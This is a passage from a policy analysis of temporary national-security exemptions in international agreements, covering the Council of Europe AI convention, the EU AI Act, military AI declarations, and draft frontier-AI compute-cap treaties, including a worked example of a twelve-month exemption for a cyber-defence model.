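The humanitarian exemption would have expired by default, which forced the Council to decide on it again, but the members chose to keep it. Dependence on the exemption helps explain why, since aid agencies and banks had adapted to the new rules. The agencies' own power explains little because they have no vote in the Council, although their largest donor, the United States, co-wrote the resolution.

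### How much these cases can prove

The table has too few cases for a statistical test, and another dozen could change the pattern. Four yes-or-no features can combine in sixteen ways, which is more than the table has rows. The cases also overlap, because the United States appears in many of them and the Security Council made the decision in three.

Famous disputes are also over-represented. Exemptions that end quietly leave fewer news reports and legal studies, and even the end of the piracy authority attracted little publicity. This probably makes temporary exemptions look more durable than they usually are. The opposite bias is also possible, because an obscure exemption that officials renew every year may go unnoticed.

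The results also depend on how one counts exemptions and when one assesses them. If each notification of border checks is a separate exemption, nearly all of them ended, but if continuous checks count as one, six countries' exemptions have lasted. In 2019 the piracy authority would have met the usual test for "renewed without end", because the Council had extended it for more than a decade and there was no sign of a final date, but it lapsed in 2022.

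The evidence is also thin on exemptions that governments refused or never requested. The Oslo landmine talks are the only refusal in the table, although negotiators almost certainly reject or discourage many requests in private. States may also break a rule without asking to be excused. Hafner-Burton and colleagues found that members of human rights treaties usually did not derogate when they faced emergencies, so a study of derogations alone would miss what most of those governments did.

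The larger studies were designed for other questions. Koremenos's sample shows how often whole agreements have end dates, but does not follow security exemptions within them. Wu's *Strategized Exit* (2024) examines 473 bilateral investment treaties across 112 countries and 50 years to see how treaty design and countries' performance affect later decisions to leave. A "sunset clause" in investment treaties keeps a host country's duties in force for a period after the treaty ends, unlike an expiry date on an exemption, which restores a rule that the exemption had lifted.

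No study appears to have followed a broad sample of temporary security exemptions to their end, so the overall renewal rate is unknown. The study by Hafner-Burton and colleagues comes closest, because it examines how long derogations last, but it covers only human rights treaties. Security Council resolutions would be a practical place to start, because they record dates and votes even for exemptions that receive little public attention.

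## Security exclusions in AI agreements already adopted

Most AI agreements adopted by governments either exclude security activity indefinitely or are not binding. Under the binding agreements with this exclusion, governments do not have to request or renew an exemption. These exclusions were permanent from the start, like the national security exception in GATT, so they are not evidence of whether temporary exemptions become permanent. The main exception is in the EU's AI Act, which has a transition period with an end date for border, visa and police databases.

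| Text | Does it bind governments? | How it treats security activity | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | Yes, once enough states ratify | Parties may leave out national security; national defence is outside it | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Yes | Excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 111 | Yes | Gives existing border, visa and police databases more time to comply | 31 December 2030 |
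| Declaration on military AI, February 2026 | No | Covers it | None reported |
| US–China statement, November 2026 | No obligation reported | Covers major military decisions | None reported |

### Security and defence in the Council of Europe convention

In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened for signature the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Governments that join must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, respect human rights when using AI. The governments' duties include assessing risks, overseeing compliance and giving people a way to complain.

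Article 3 treats national security and national defence differently. Under paragraph 2, a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities that protect its national security interests (Council of Europe, 2024), so a government could still choose to apply it to its intelligence services. The exemption comes with an "understanding" that these activities will comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Paragraph 4 excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the convention without giving parties a choice or setting conditions.

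The drafters' explanatory report to the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) interprets the national security exclusion narrowly. Under this reading, the convention still applies to a welfare office that uses the same system as an intelligence service, and to ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. However, the convention does not define national security, and *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) points out that the explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation.

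The AI convention does not require a government to tell anyone when it relies on the national security exclusion, whereas a government that derogates from the European Convention on Human Rights must notify the Council of Europe's secretary general and give its reasons. Each party to the AI convention must declare how it will deal with private companies, and report regularly on how it applies the rules to them and to public authorities. Neither duty covers the security work that a party has excluded, so other governments may never learn how much of it there is.

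The convention is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). In October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still listed the EU as the only one of 21 signatories to have ratified. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe and intends to join the convention in place of its 27 states, so the three ratifications by members will probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

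Ukraine declared that the convention will not apply in territory occupied by Russia until the aggression has completely ended and Ukraine has regained its territory and control of its border and restored constitutional order there. This limit is at least meant to end, though it has no fixed end date. It is only loosely a security exemption, because it concerns places where Ukraine cannot enforce its laws.

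### Who wanted the exclusions

The European Union pressed for the national security exclusion, and the United States argued against it. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), Wade Hoxtell of the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, reconstructs the talks partly from interviews. Hoxtell reports that the European Commission negotiated for the EU while member states were still debating the AI Act. Once they had agreed to keep national security out of the act, they gave the Commission no mandate to include national security in the convention.

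American officials gave two reasons for the convention to cover national security. Any government could eventually ask to join, and they thought security obligations would keep out countries that disregard human rights, such as China. They also thought that if the convention was to set a global standard, countries that respect human rights should not exempt themselves on security grounds. They conceded when the EU and other states refused to change their position. The United States had taken the opposite side in the disputes over the International Criminal Court and landmines, when it sought an exemption itself. It signed the convention in 2024, but Hoxtell thinks it very unlikely to ratify under President Trump.

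This account is plausible but hard to confirm, because the drafting sessions were confidential and, as Stoyanova explains, the Council of Europe does not publish governments' negotiating positions. Two other sources support the part about the EU. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Babická and Giacomin, 2024) reports that the Commission lobbied for an explicit exclusion to match the AI Act. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*, a summary of press reporting from the time, also links the Commission's position to the AI Act.

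The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national legislators, tried to narrow the exclusions in April 2024. Its rapporteur, the Icelandic member Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, drafted a replacement for paragraph 2 that would have let a party restrict the convention only where AI activities were "necessary" to protect national security or defence (Ævarsdóttir 2024, *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). She also proposed deleting the separate exclusion for defence. The Assembly as a whole proposed limits on invoking national security, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty, but Concerns Remain*. Governments kept both paragraphs unchanged. Ævarsdóttir complained that a drafting group restricted to potential parties had settled some questions of scope at the last minute, leaving the wider committee no time to analyse them.

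Her version had no end date either. The critics wanted governments to justify each exclusion but did not ask for them to expire. A time limit is useful when other members want a particular state to follow the rule later, as they did with France's war crimes opt-out. In the AI talks, nearly every government had security services that would benefit from the exclusion, so few had a reason to bargain for a time limit.

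### How the AI Act's exclusion grew

The AI Act of 2024 regulates the sale and use of AI systems in the EU, with the strictest duties for those it classes as high-risk. Like the Schengen Borders Code, it is EU law that binds the member governments that negotiated it with the European Parliament. Article 2(3) leaves those governments' powers over national security untouched. It also excludes systems sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army, an intelligence service or a private contractor.

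The word "exclusively" makes this exclusion narrower than the convention's, which covers any activity "related to" national security. If police use a military surveillance system to investigate ordinary crime, the act applies to that use. But outsiders would often struggle to discover it, because the system itself may be secret.

The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only military purposes. Hoxtell describes how member states then insisted that intelligence and other security work also be excluded. They relied on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The final act adopted their position, and the EU then carried it into the convention.

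The exclusion may also be hard to reopen. Once the convention is in force, a conference of its parties will interpret it and consider amendments. The recitals prepared for the EU's ratification, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2025)265*, instruct the Commission to "refrain from discussing or taking any position" at that conference on AI activities that protect national security. A Council of the EU document contains the same passage. The EU's silence would matter because it is seeking 27 votes in the conference.

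### Reasons for leaving security out, and the replies

Governments' best legal argument concerns defence. The Council of Europe's founding statute puts national defence outside the organisation's scope, and the drafters of the AI convention copied its wording. Babická and Giacomin, of the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, reply that the same statute makes the Council of Europe responsible for human rights. They add that governments may derogate from the European Convention on Human Rights in wartime, which would be unnecessary if its rules did not apply to defence. This shows that the Council of Europe could have regulated how military AI affects people's rights, but not that its members had to. The statute's limit concerns defence, so it does not explain why the AI convention also excludes national security.

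EU governments justified the national security exclusion on grounds of sovereignty. This argument is strong inside the EU, which cannot use powers its members have not given it. It is weaker for a treaty, because governments limit their own sovereignty whenever they join one. The EU's decision to join in place of its members strengthens the argument, since the EU cannot accept national security duties on their behalf. But the members could have joined alongside it, and the recitals allow for this if the EU fails to get its 27 votes.

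Secrecy is a more practical concern. The convention requires governments to document AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, and to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. An intelligence service could not warn a suspect that the stranger messaging him was a chatbot. But governments can give the documents to authorised bodies instead of the person affected, and they must notify people only "as appropriate for the context". Secrecy is therefore a better reason to give intelligence services special procedures than to exclude them completely.

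Critics also argue that human rights law already allows for security needs. Governments may restrict privacy or free expression to protect national security, but only if the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL 2023) notes in a paper on the draft convention that the latitude judges give governments does not amount to blanket exceptions. ECNL's legal expert Francesca Fanucci, quoted in SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention*, said the final text's principles and duties were so broad and "fraught with caveats" that she questioned whether anyone could enforce them effectively.

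Defenders of the exclusion can answer that it leaves those older rights in place. If a European government uses AI to spy on someone unlawfully, that person can still go to the European Court of Human Rights. But the victim loses the convention's specific protections, such as risk assessments and records of how a system works. These matter because people can rarely challenge a system they do not know about. The Court also has no authority over the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel or Uruguay, which have all signed the AI convention.

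Overall, the governments' reasons support the defence exclusion better than the national security one. A necessity test like Ævarsdóttir's would have let intelligence services keep their secrets while requiring their governments to justify what they excluded.

### A dated exemption for border and police databases

Article 111 of the AI Act temporarily exempts AI components of the large EU databases listed in Annex X, which serve border, visa, asylum and police authorities. These databases include the Schengen Information System, through which police and border guards share alerts about people and stolen property, and Eurodac, which holds the fingerprints of asylum seekers. Under the act as adopted in 2024, components in service before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply. The act's bans on certain uses of AI apply to them without this delay.

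The Commission's 2021 proposal would have left existing components outside the act indefinitely, unless later changes to the database laws significantly altered a component's design or purpose. The final act instead ends this database exemption on a fixed date. The national security exclusion grew during the same negotiations.

This case resembles the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention gave its members to destroy their stockpiles. The authorities that benefit do security work, but the exemption seems to exist more because large, connected systems are hard to rebuild than because of any danger. The advantage over other public bodies is also small, since under the 2024 text, high-risk systems that those bodies already use must comply by 2 August 2030, about five months before the databases must. The databases also got an extra year to add components before the cut-off.

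That cut-off keeps the exempt group from growing after August 2027, much as the 1996 landmine deferral covered only mines already made. It also gives authorities a reason to install new components before then.

The database exemption has the two features that best predicted that earlier exemptions would end. It expires by default, and the agencies that run and use the databases cannot extend it themselves. To extend it, the Commission would have to propose a new law, and the Parliament and member governments would have to approve it. But those governments also use the databases, and in 2024 they helped lengthen the time limits on their own border checks. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing several other deadlines in the AI Act, though not this one. If lawmakers get used to moving the act's dates, the 2030 deadline will become less credible.

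The public may find it hard to tell whether the databases comply in 2031, because the act requires police and migration authorities to register high-risk systems in a non-public section of an EU register.

A smaller exemption in Article 46 lets a national authority approve a high-risk system before the required assessment is complete, for "exceptional reasons of public security". The approval lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues, but the act sets no maximum length. In an emergency, police can start using the system without approval and ask for it during or after use. If the authority refuses, the police must stop using the system at once and discard the results.

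### Military AI in the political texts of 2026

Governments discuss military AI mostly in separate forums, although some draft treaties on frontier AI would cover it too. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) found that many of these talks were still exploratory in 2025, with governments working on terminology and listing their concerns.

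An agreement's terminology can also create an exclusion. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human intervention, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on discussing only "lethal" ones. Most other states wanted to drop the word, and some warned that it could create a loophole for weapons that injure people or damage property. Bruun and colleagues report wide support for a compromise in which the text would state that a weapon is not excluded merely because it can be used without killing anyone. If a definition leaves a weapon out, its users don't need an exemption, and there is no date when other governments must reconsider the exclusion.

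On 5 February 2026, at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a declaration on military AI. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. Signatories also agreed to share information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security". The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* reports that the declaration is not legally binding. Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not.

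Support had fallen since the two earlier summits, where about 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a more modest document. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. Others hesitated because of tension between the United States and its European allies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries do. The same fear is an argument for leaving military AI out of a binding treaty, especially one that those adversaries have not joined.

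In November 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this will work. The agreement covers a kind of activity that the European texts exclude, but other governments have no reported way to check whether either country follows it.

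## Temporary security exemptions in draft frontier-AI treaties

Researchers have drafted treaties to limit frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), but governments have not adopted any of them. None of the drafts discussed here expressly grants a temporary exemption for defence or cyber security, but the most detailed one would let the United States and China jointly create an exemption for these purposes without having to set an end date.

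The Council of Europe's AI convention and the EU's AI Act exclude national security. The draft frontier-AI treaties instead limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that any developer can use to train a model, whether it is an army, a company or a university. A government that wanted more freedom for its armed forces would therefore have to ask for an exemption, and other governments could set a time limit in return.

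### What the MIRI draft prohibits and permits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, which its draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose these limits:

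| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. The upper limit on training compute is deliberately low. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The owners of these models could keep running them, so an army and its rivals would all keep the AI they had when the treaty took effect.

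Under Article IV, each party promises not to exceed the limits or let anyone in its jurisdiction exceed them. The article has no exception for armed forces or intelligence agencies, but it allows the treaty's technical body to authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the body's director-general considers safe. A carve-out may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under the body's oversight, and the draft sets no maximum size or end date for it.

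MIRI's *Summary* describes the permitted runs as specialised, for example for narrow safety or medical purposes. A model that finds and repairs security flaws fits that description poorly, because an attacker could also use it to find flaws. But the wording would allow such a model if the director-general judged it safe.

Article VII would require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia, in a declared and monitored facility. (Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.) It makes some allowance for sites that are sensitive for national security, where foreign inspectors could have less physical access and rely more on automated methods. Scher and colleagues explain that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres. The training limits would still apply at these sites, and operators would have to switch the chips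 off if the technical body could not get enough assurance.

This provision relaxes inspections and leaves the limits in place, but its effect could be similar to an exemption from the limits. Scher and colleagues think chip owners could probably bypass today's remote monitoring. If verification at military sites relied most heavily on that monitoring, a government could exceed the limit there without asking for an exemption, and other parties might not notice.

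### Who could create an exemption

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty. It would decide by consensus, and either country could veto any decision of the technical body. Together they could amend the treaty to exempt their armed forces. Without amending it, they could also let the technical body exempt cyber defence or raise the compute limit for everyone. Other parties could recommend amendments and take part in a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote.

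The draft contains one time-limited power to change the rules. If inaction poses a security risk, the director-general can change the compute limits immediately, and the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The drafters probably meant this power for tightening the limits, but the wording also allows loosening them. Under looser limits, thirty days would be long enough to train a powerful model. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 10,000 H100s need a little over a day to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so they could reach 10²⁵ in about twelve days.

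An exemption might be harder to end than to grant. The draft has no procedure for withdrawing one, and if the technical body tried, either council member could apparently veto its decision. The United States could then keep an American exemption in force against everyone else's wishes, much as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto the termination of a measure that has no end date. China's inspectors must approve every training run above 10²² FLOP, so they could block the next American model, but they could not stop the United States from using one it had already trained.

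The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has another version of the treaty, titled *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It sets the same training limits, but more governments share the power to change them.

| Question | Paper | Web version |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the council? | The United States and China, with room for others | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
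| Who approves a carve-out? | The technical body, unless a council member vetoes it | Two-thirds of the council |
| Who can change compute limits and definitions? | The technical body, unless a council member vetoes it | The agency's staff, with a majority of the council |
| Who can amend the treaty? | The council, by consensus | All parties; any one can block |
| What if nobody answers a request to train between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP? | The run cannot start | The run may start after 30 days, unless the agency has asked for more time |

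In the web version, no country has a veto in the council, so a majority could presumably end an exemption without the beneficiary's consent. That would make it easier to keep exemptions temporary, but it would also make the treaty less attractive to the United States and China, which could each be outvoted on their own security.

Both versions have unlimited duration. A state may withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Before leaving, it must disable its large chip clusters or place them under approved control. Other parties could still use force against it if it later tried to build superintelligence. If these terms were enforced, withdrawal would be a much worse substitute for an exemption than it was for the five states that left the Mine Ban Treaty.

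### A cap without exceptions and an exempt multinational project

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would ban the "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, with no exemptions. The parties would review the limit at least once a year, and a future international agency could lift it if there were compelling evidence that the agency could build and deploy superintelligence safely. A state could withdraw on six months' notice.

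The MIRI draft mainly limits training, so if governments later added an exemption, a state that had lawfully trained a large model under it could probably go on running the model after its permission to train had ended. Miotti's wording bans possession and use, so keeping the model would break the treaty unless the exemption covered possession too.

In a separate 2023 proposal, Miotti, Hausenloy and Dennis suggested a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be exempt from the limit on everyone else. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans at a wide variety of intellectual tasks.) The attraction is that no single country would gain an advantage from the exemption. Miotti's treaty text does not include the consortium, although the treaty's future agency would do research on highly powerful AI.

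The main objection to such a project is that AI could escape human control no matter who built it, so a treaty should have no exceptions. If the limit is low enough to be safe, governments will want to exceed it for their own important projects. If it is so high that nobody can be sure it is safe, the consortium cannot safely exceed it either. People may also accept a ban on a dangerous technology that applies to everyone, but not one that lets a privileged group build it for them.

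This objection is strongest against an open-ended project that could train ever larger models, and weaker against a small, fixed exemption, because the limit includes a safety margin. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, below the level at which they expect AI to be dangerous, partly to allow for better training methods. A modest exemption would use up some of that margin, though nobody knows how large the margin is.

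### When the whole treaty expires

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how governments should decide when to relax a compute limit for everyone. It grades possible conditions for doing so on accuracy (whether they track the real level of risk), verifiability (whether all parties can tell if a condition has been met), sovereignty (how much freedom they leave each state), and precedent (how well they have worked in earlier treaties).

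| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
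| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions left for later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Finke gives accuracy the most weight and precedent the least, but recommends a compromise because nobody yet knows how to define sufficient progress in safety. The treaty would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on conditions within the five years, they could extend the treaty for another two years or end it. A state could withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke bases the notice period on the shortest time taken so far to build a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if a country outside the treaty started to build one.

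These five years are the term of the whole treaty, so expiry by default would free every state from the limit, whereas the expiry of an exemption would return one state to it. Under Finke's proposal, a government that wanted no limits could refuse both the new conditions and the extension. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of members could approve the next phase if agreement among all members seemed too unlikely. The paper also warns that AI developers who expected the treaty to lapse could spend its last months preparing for much larger training runs.

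An exemption can also last until the treaty itself expires. If a state received a twelve-month exemption at the start of the treaty's fifth year and the parties then did not extend the treaty, that state would never have to return to the limit.

The global AI project in Finke's table resembles the exempt consortium, because the limits would still bind everyone else. Finke doubts that many governments would want it, since the project could become powerful compared with any single member. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could also keep the limits in force by staying out.

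### A worked example: a twelve-month exemption for a cyber model

Suppose the United States obtained a twelve-month exemption from the MIRI limits to train one model with 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the ordinary maximum, to find and repair flaws in government software. After the exemption expired, it could not train another, but it would still have the model, and its engineers would still know how they had built it.

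The amount of compute would not be extraordinary. MIRI cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. The first was OpenAI's GPT-4. A new model trained with that much compute would be more capable than GPT-4, however, because training methods have improved.

Scher and colleagues assume, based on past trends, that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After *t* years, training a model as capable as the exempt one would take 10²⁵ / 3ᵗ FLOP. That figure reaches 10²⁴ when 3ᵗ = 10, so *t* = log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 years.

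| Time after training | Compute needed for an equal model | Ordinary rule under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 10²⁵ FLOP | Prohibited |
| 1 year, when the exemption ends | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| 2.1 years | 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval |
| 6.3 years | 10²² FLOP | Allowed without a report |

The beneficiary's advantage would therefore outlast the exemption by about 1.1 years. Other parties could lawfully train an equal model only after that, within the ordinary limit and with the inspectors' approval. If the limits never changed, after 6.3 years anyone with 16 H100s could train an equal model in about a week without telling the inspectors.

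These dates depend on how fast training methods improve, which is why the MIRI draft also restricts research. If the restrictions slowed progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, it would take 5.7 years before an equally capable model could be trained within the 10²⁴ limit. If they stopped progress, such a model could never be trained within it. Research restrictions would keep the limit effective, but they would also prolong the advantage of any state that had once been exempt from it.

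A breakthrough would bring models under the limit sooner. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. After another discovery of that size, an equally capable model would need 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would fall under the limit after less than four months of ordinary progress.

Renewing the exemption each year at 10²⁵ FLOP would also let the beneficiary train a more capable model each time. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, as assumed above, a model trained two years after the first would be as capable as one that had originally needed 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To keep the permitted capability constant, the parties would have to reduce the exempt amount by two-thirds every year.

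The United States could also keep improving its first model after the exemption had expired. The draft prohibits further training with more than 10²³ FLOP but requires no approval for runs below 10²² FLOP. Engineers could make many small updates, for example to train the model on newly discovered flaws.

### What a year means in cyber security

Anthropic, an American AI company, withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* cites General Joshua Rudd, head of the US National Security Agency and Cyber Command, as saying that Mythos needed only hours to get into nearly all of their classified systems. By June, Anthropic had released a scaled-back version, Fable 5, to the public.

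The Mythos episode suggests that a weaker form of a capability too dangerous to release can be publicly available a few months later. A twelve-month exemption would be long by that standard. But this is a single case and does not measure how fast these abilities improve.

It would also be long compared with the gap between the two leading countries. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead could grow substantially if the treaty froze China's progress while the United States trained a stronger model, and it could disappear if only China were exempt.

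The beneficiary could train the model in about twelve days on 10,000 H100s, so it would spend most of a twelve-month term using it. Engineers might need months to repair the flaws that the model found in its first days. Negotiators could therefore set one term of a few weeks for training and a longer one for supervised use. If a single twelve-month term covered both, the beneficiary could use the remaining months to train a second model, unless the exemption limited it to one.

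### Clause designs and the cases they resemble

Each of the following clauses addresses a different part of the problem, and a treaty could combine them.

| Clause | Requirement | Closest historical case | Outcome of that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic end | Permission stops on a fixed date and nobody can renew it | War crimes opt-out | Lapsed |
| Joint approval | Permission stops unless the United States and China both renew it | Peacekeepers' immunity | Lapsed, partly replaced |
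| Inspection | Foreign inspectors check the training and later use | Submarine fuel | Not yet used |
| Deletion | The beneficiary destroys the model | Chemical stockpiles | Overran, then ended |
| Sealing | The model stays in a locked and monitored facility | Smallpox virus stocks | Renewed without end |

Ending the exemption on a fixed date, with no renewal, is the most reliable way to stop further training, but it would do little about the first model trained under the exemption. Colombia's seven-year war crimes opt-out ended on schedule, but it still covers crimes committed during those years. A treaty would have to state that permission to keep and use the model ends too, as Miotti's ban on possession would imply.

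**Joint approval.** The United States lost its peacekeepers' immunity because enough governments with no stake in the exemption abstained. A council of two might not include any such government. If only the United States had an exemption, China would have good reason not to renew it. If both had one, each could approve the other's to protect its own, much as European governments tolerate each other's border checks. The web version's council of fifteen would be more able to refuse, because most of its members would not benefit from the exemptions.

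Under the MIRI draft, Chinese inspectors would have to visit the American site, verify the training code and approve the run in writing. Washington would probably object if the model were designed to find weaknesses in US government systems. Naval reactors raise the same conflict between secrecy and inspection. Inspectors could count the chips and measure their electricity use without seeing the code, but they could not determine from this whether the model was defensive. Even with full access, they might struggle to tell, since finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it.

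Destroying the model would be the best solution if anyone could verify it. But unlike a chemical shell, a trained model is a file of numbers that its owner can copy before deleting the original. The MIRI draft requires certificates for the destruction of AI chips but has no equivalent for models. A hidden copy could also run on far fewer chips than developers used to train it, and the draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Inspectors could confirm that a government had deleted its declared copy, just as they confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared chemical weapons, but they could not rule out hidden copies.

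Governments may prefer sealing a model to losing it, because a sealed model would remain available in an emergency. But they could always find a reason to keep it, as they have with the smallpox virus. An exemption "until critical systems are secure" would never clearly end, because new software flaws appear constantly.

Technology could eventually make sealing more dependable. Scher and colleagues discuss hardware locks that would disable a chip unless several countries approved its continued operation. An exempt model that could run only on such chips would stop running if the countries could not agree. Scher and colleagues estimate that secure mechanisms of this kind need another two to five years of development, so a treaty signed soon could not rely on them.

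Negotiators have more control over what engineers learn. The MIRI draft requires monitored runs to use only techniques on an approved list. If an exemption raised the compute limit but kept that list, the engineers would learn less that could help them or others build a stronger model later. Most of the beneficiary's advantage would then come from the model itself, and the model's compute budget would limit its capabilities.

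An exemption is most likely to stay temporary if it covers a single training run, specifies approved methods, cannot be renewed and separately requires use of the model to end. This last requirement would be the weakest, because no inspector could prove that every copy of the model had been deleted.

### The price of membership

Washington and Beijing may refuse any treaty that binds their armed forces immediately. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) explains that both expect AI to bring major military advantages in tasks from intelligence analysis to target selection. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for reporting incidents, with no enforcement or verification. The MIRI draft would require far more, and Scher and colleagues themselves expect major powers to join only if the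 treaty suits their national security and economic interests.

Another argument for an exemption is defensive. Scher and colleagues expect a period in which AI can be used to attack critical systems before anyone has used it to secure them, and a stronger defensive model might shorten that period. The MIRI draft also authorises cyber operations to sabotage illegal AI projects as a last resort, and a government could argue that it needs a powerful model for that task.

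The need for a security exemption may be limited, because under the MIRI draft governments could keep using the models they already had, and a rival that obeyed the treaty could not train a much stronger model to attack them. The exemption would mainly protect against countries outside the treaty and members that secretly broke it.

The United States and China would also have to agree on who gets an exemption. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Exempting only the United States, even for a year, would probably drive China away because the resulting advantage would outlast the exemption. Exempting both countries would be easier to negotiate, but it would temporarily release the states whose restraint matters most, since most frontier AI development takes place there. Other governments might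 then ask why they should obey a limit that the leading countries are exempt from, as non-nuclear states ask about the five nuclear powers.

An exemption would also make violations harder to identify. Every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal if the treaty allows no exceptions, but under an exemption, inspectors who found a run that large would have to establish who was conducting it, for what purpose and under which permission. They might have to do this in a military facility where their access was limited.

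The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If they are right, neither country should need an exemption to persuade it to join. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit. A secret cyber programme would be hard to reconcile with that approach.

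The argument that an exemption would defeat the treaty is stronger if the exemption allows repeated training, because each new model would extend the beneficiary's lead. If the realistic alternative is no treaty, there is a stronger case for using an exemption to persuade countries to join. Without a treaty, both countries could train models using far more than 10²⁵ FLOP every year, so limiting each to one exempt model would be a considerable improvement.

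Before granting such an exemption, negotiators could offer concessions that weaken the limit less. They could protect military secrets during inspections, guarantee the continued use of existing models, or allow countries a little more compute to update those models for cyber defence. The MIRI draft already contains the first two in some form. If the United States and China still insisted on training new models, other governments would have the most bargaining power before the treaty took effect, because under the paper's version they would have no vote afterwards.
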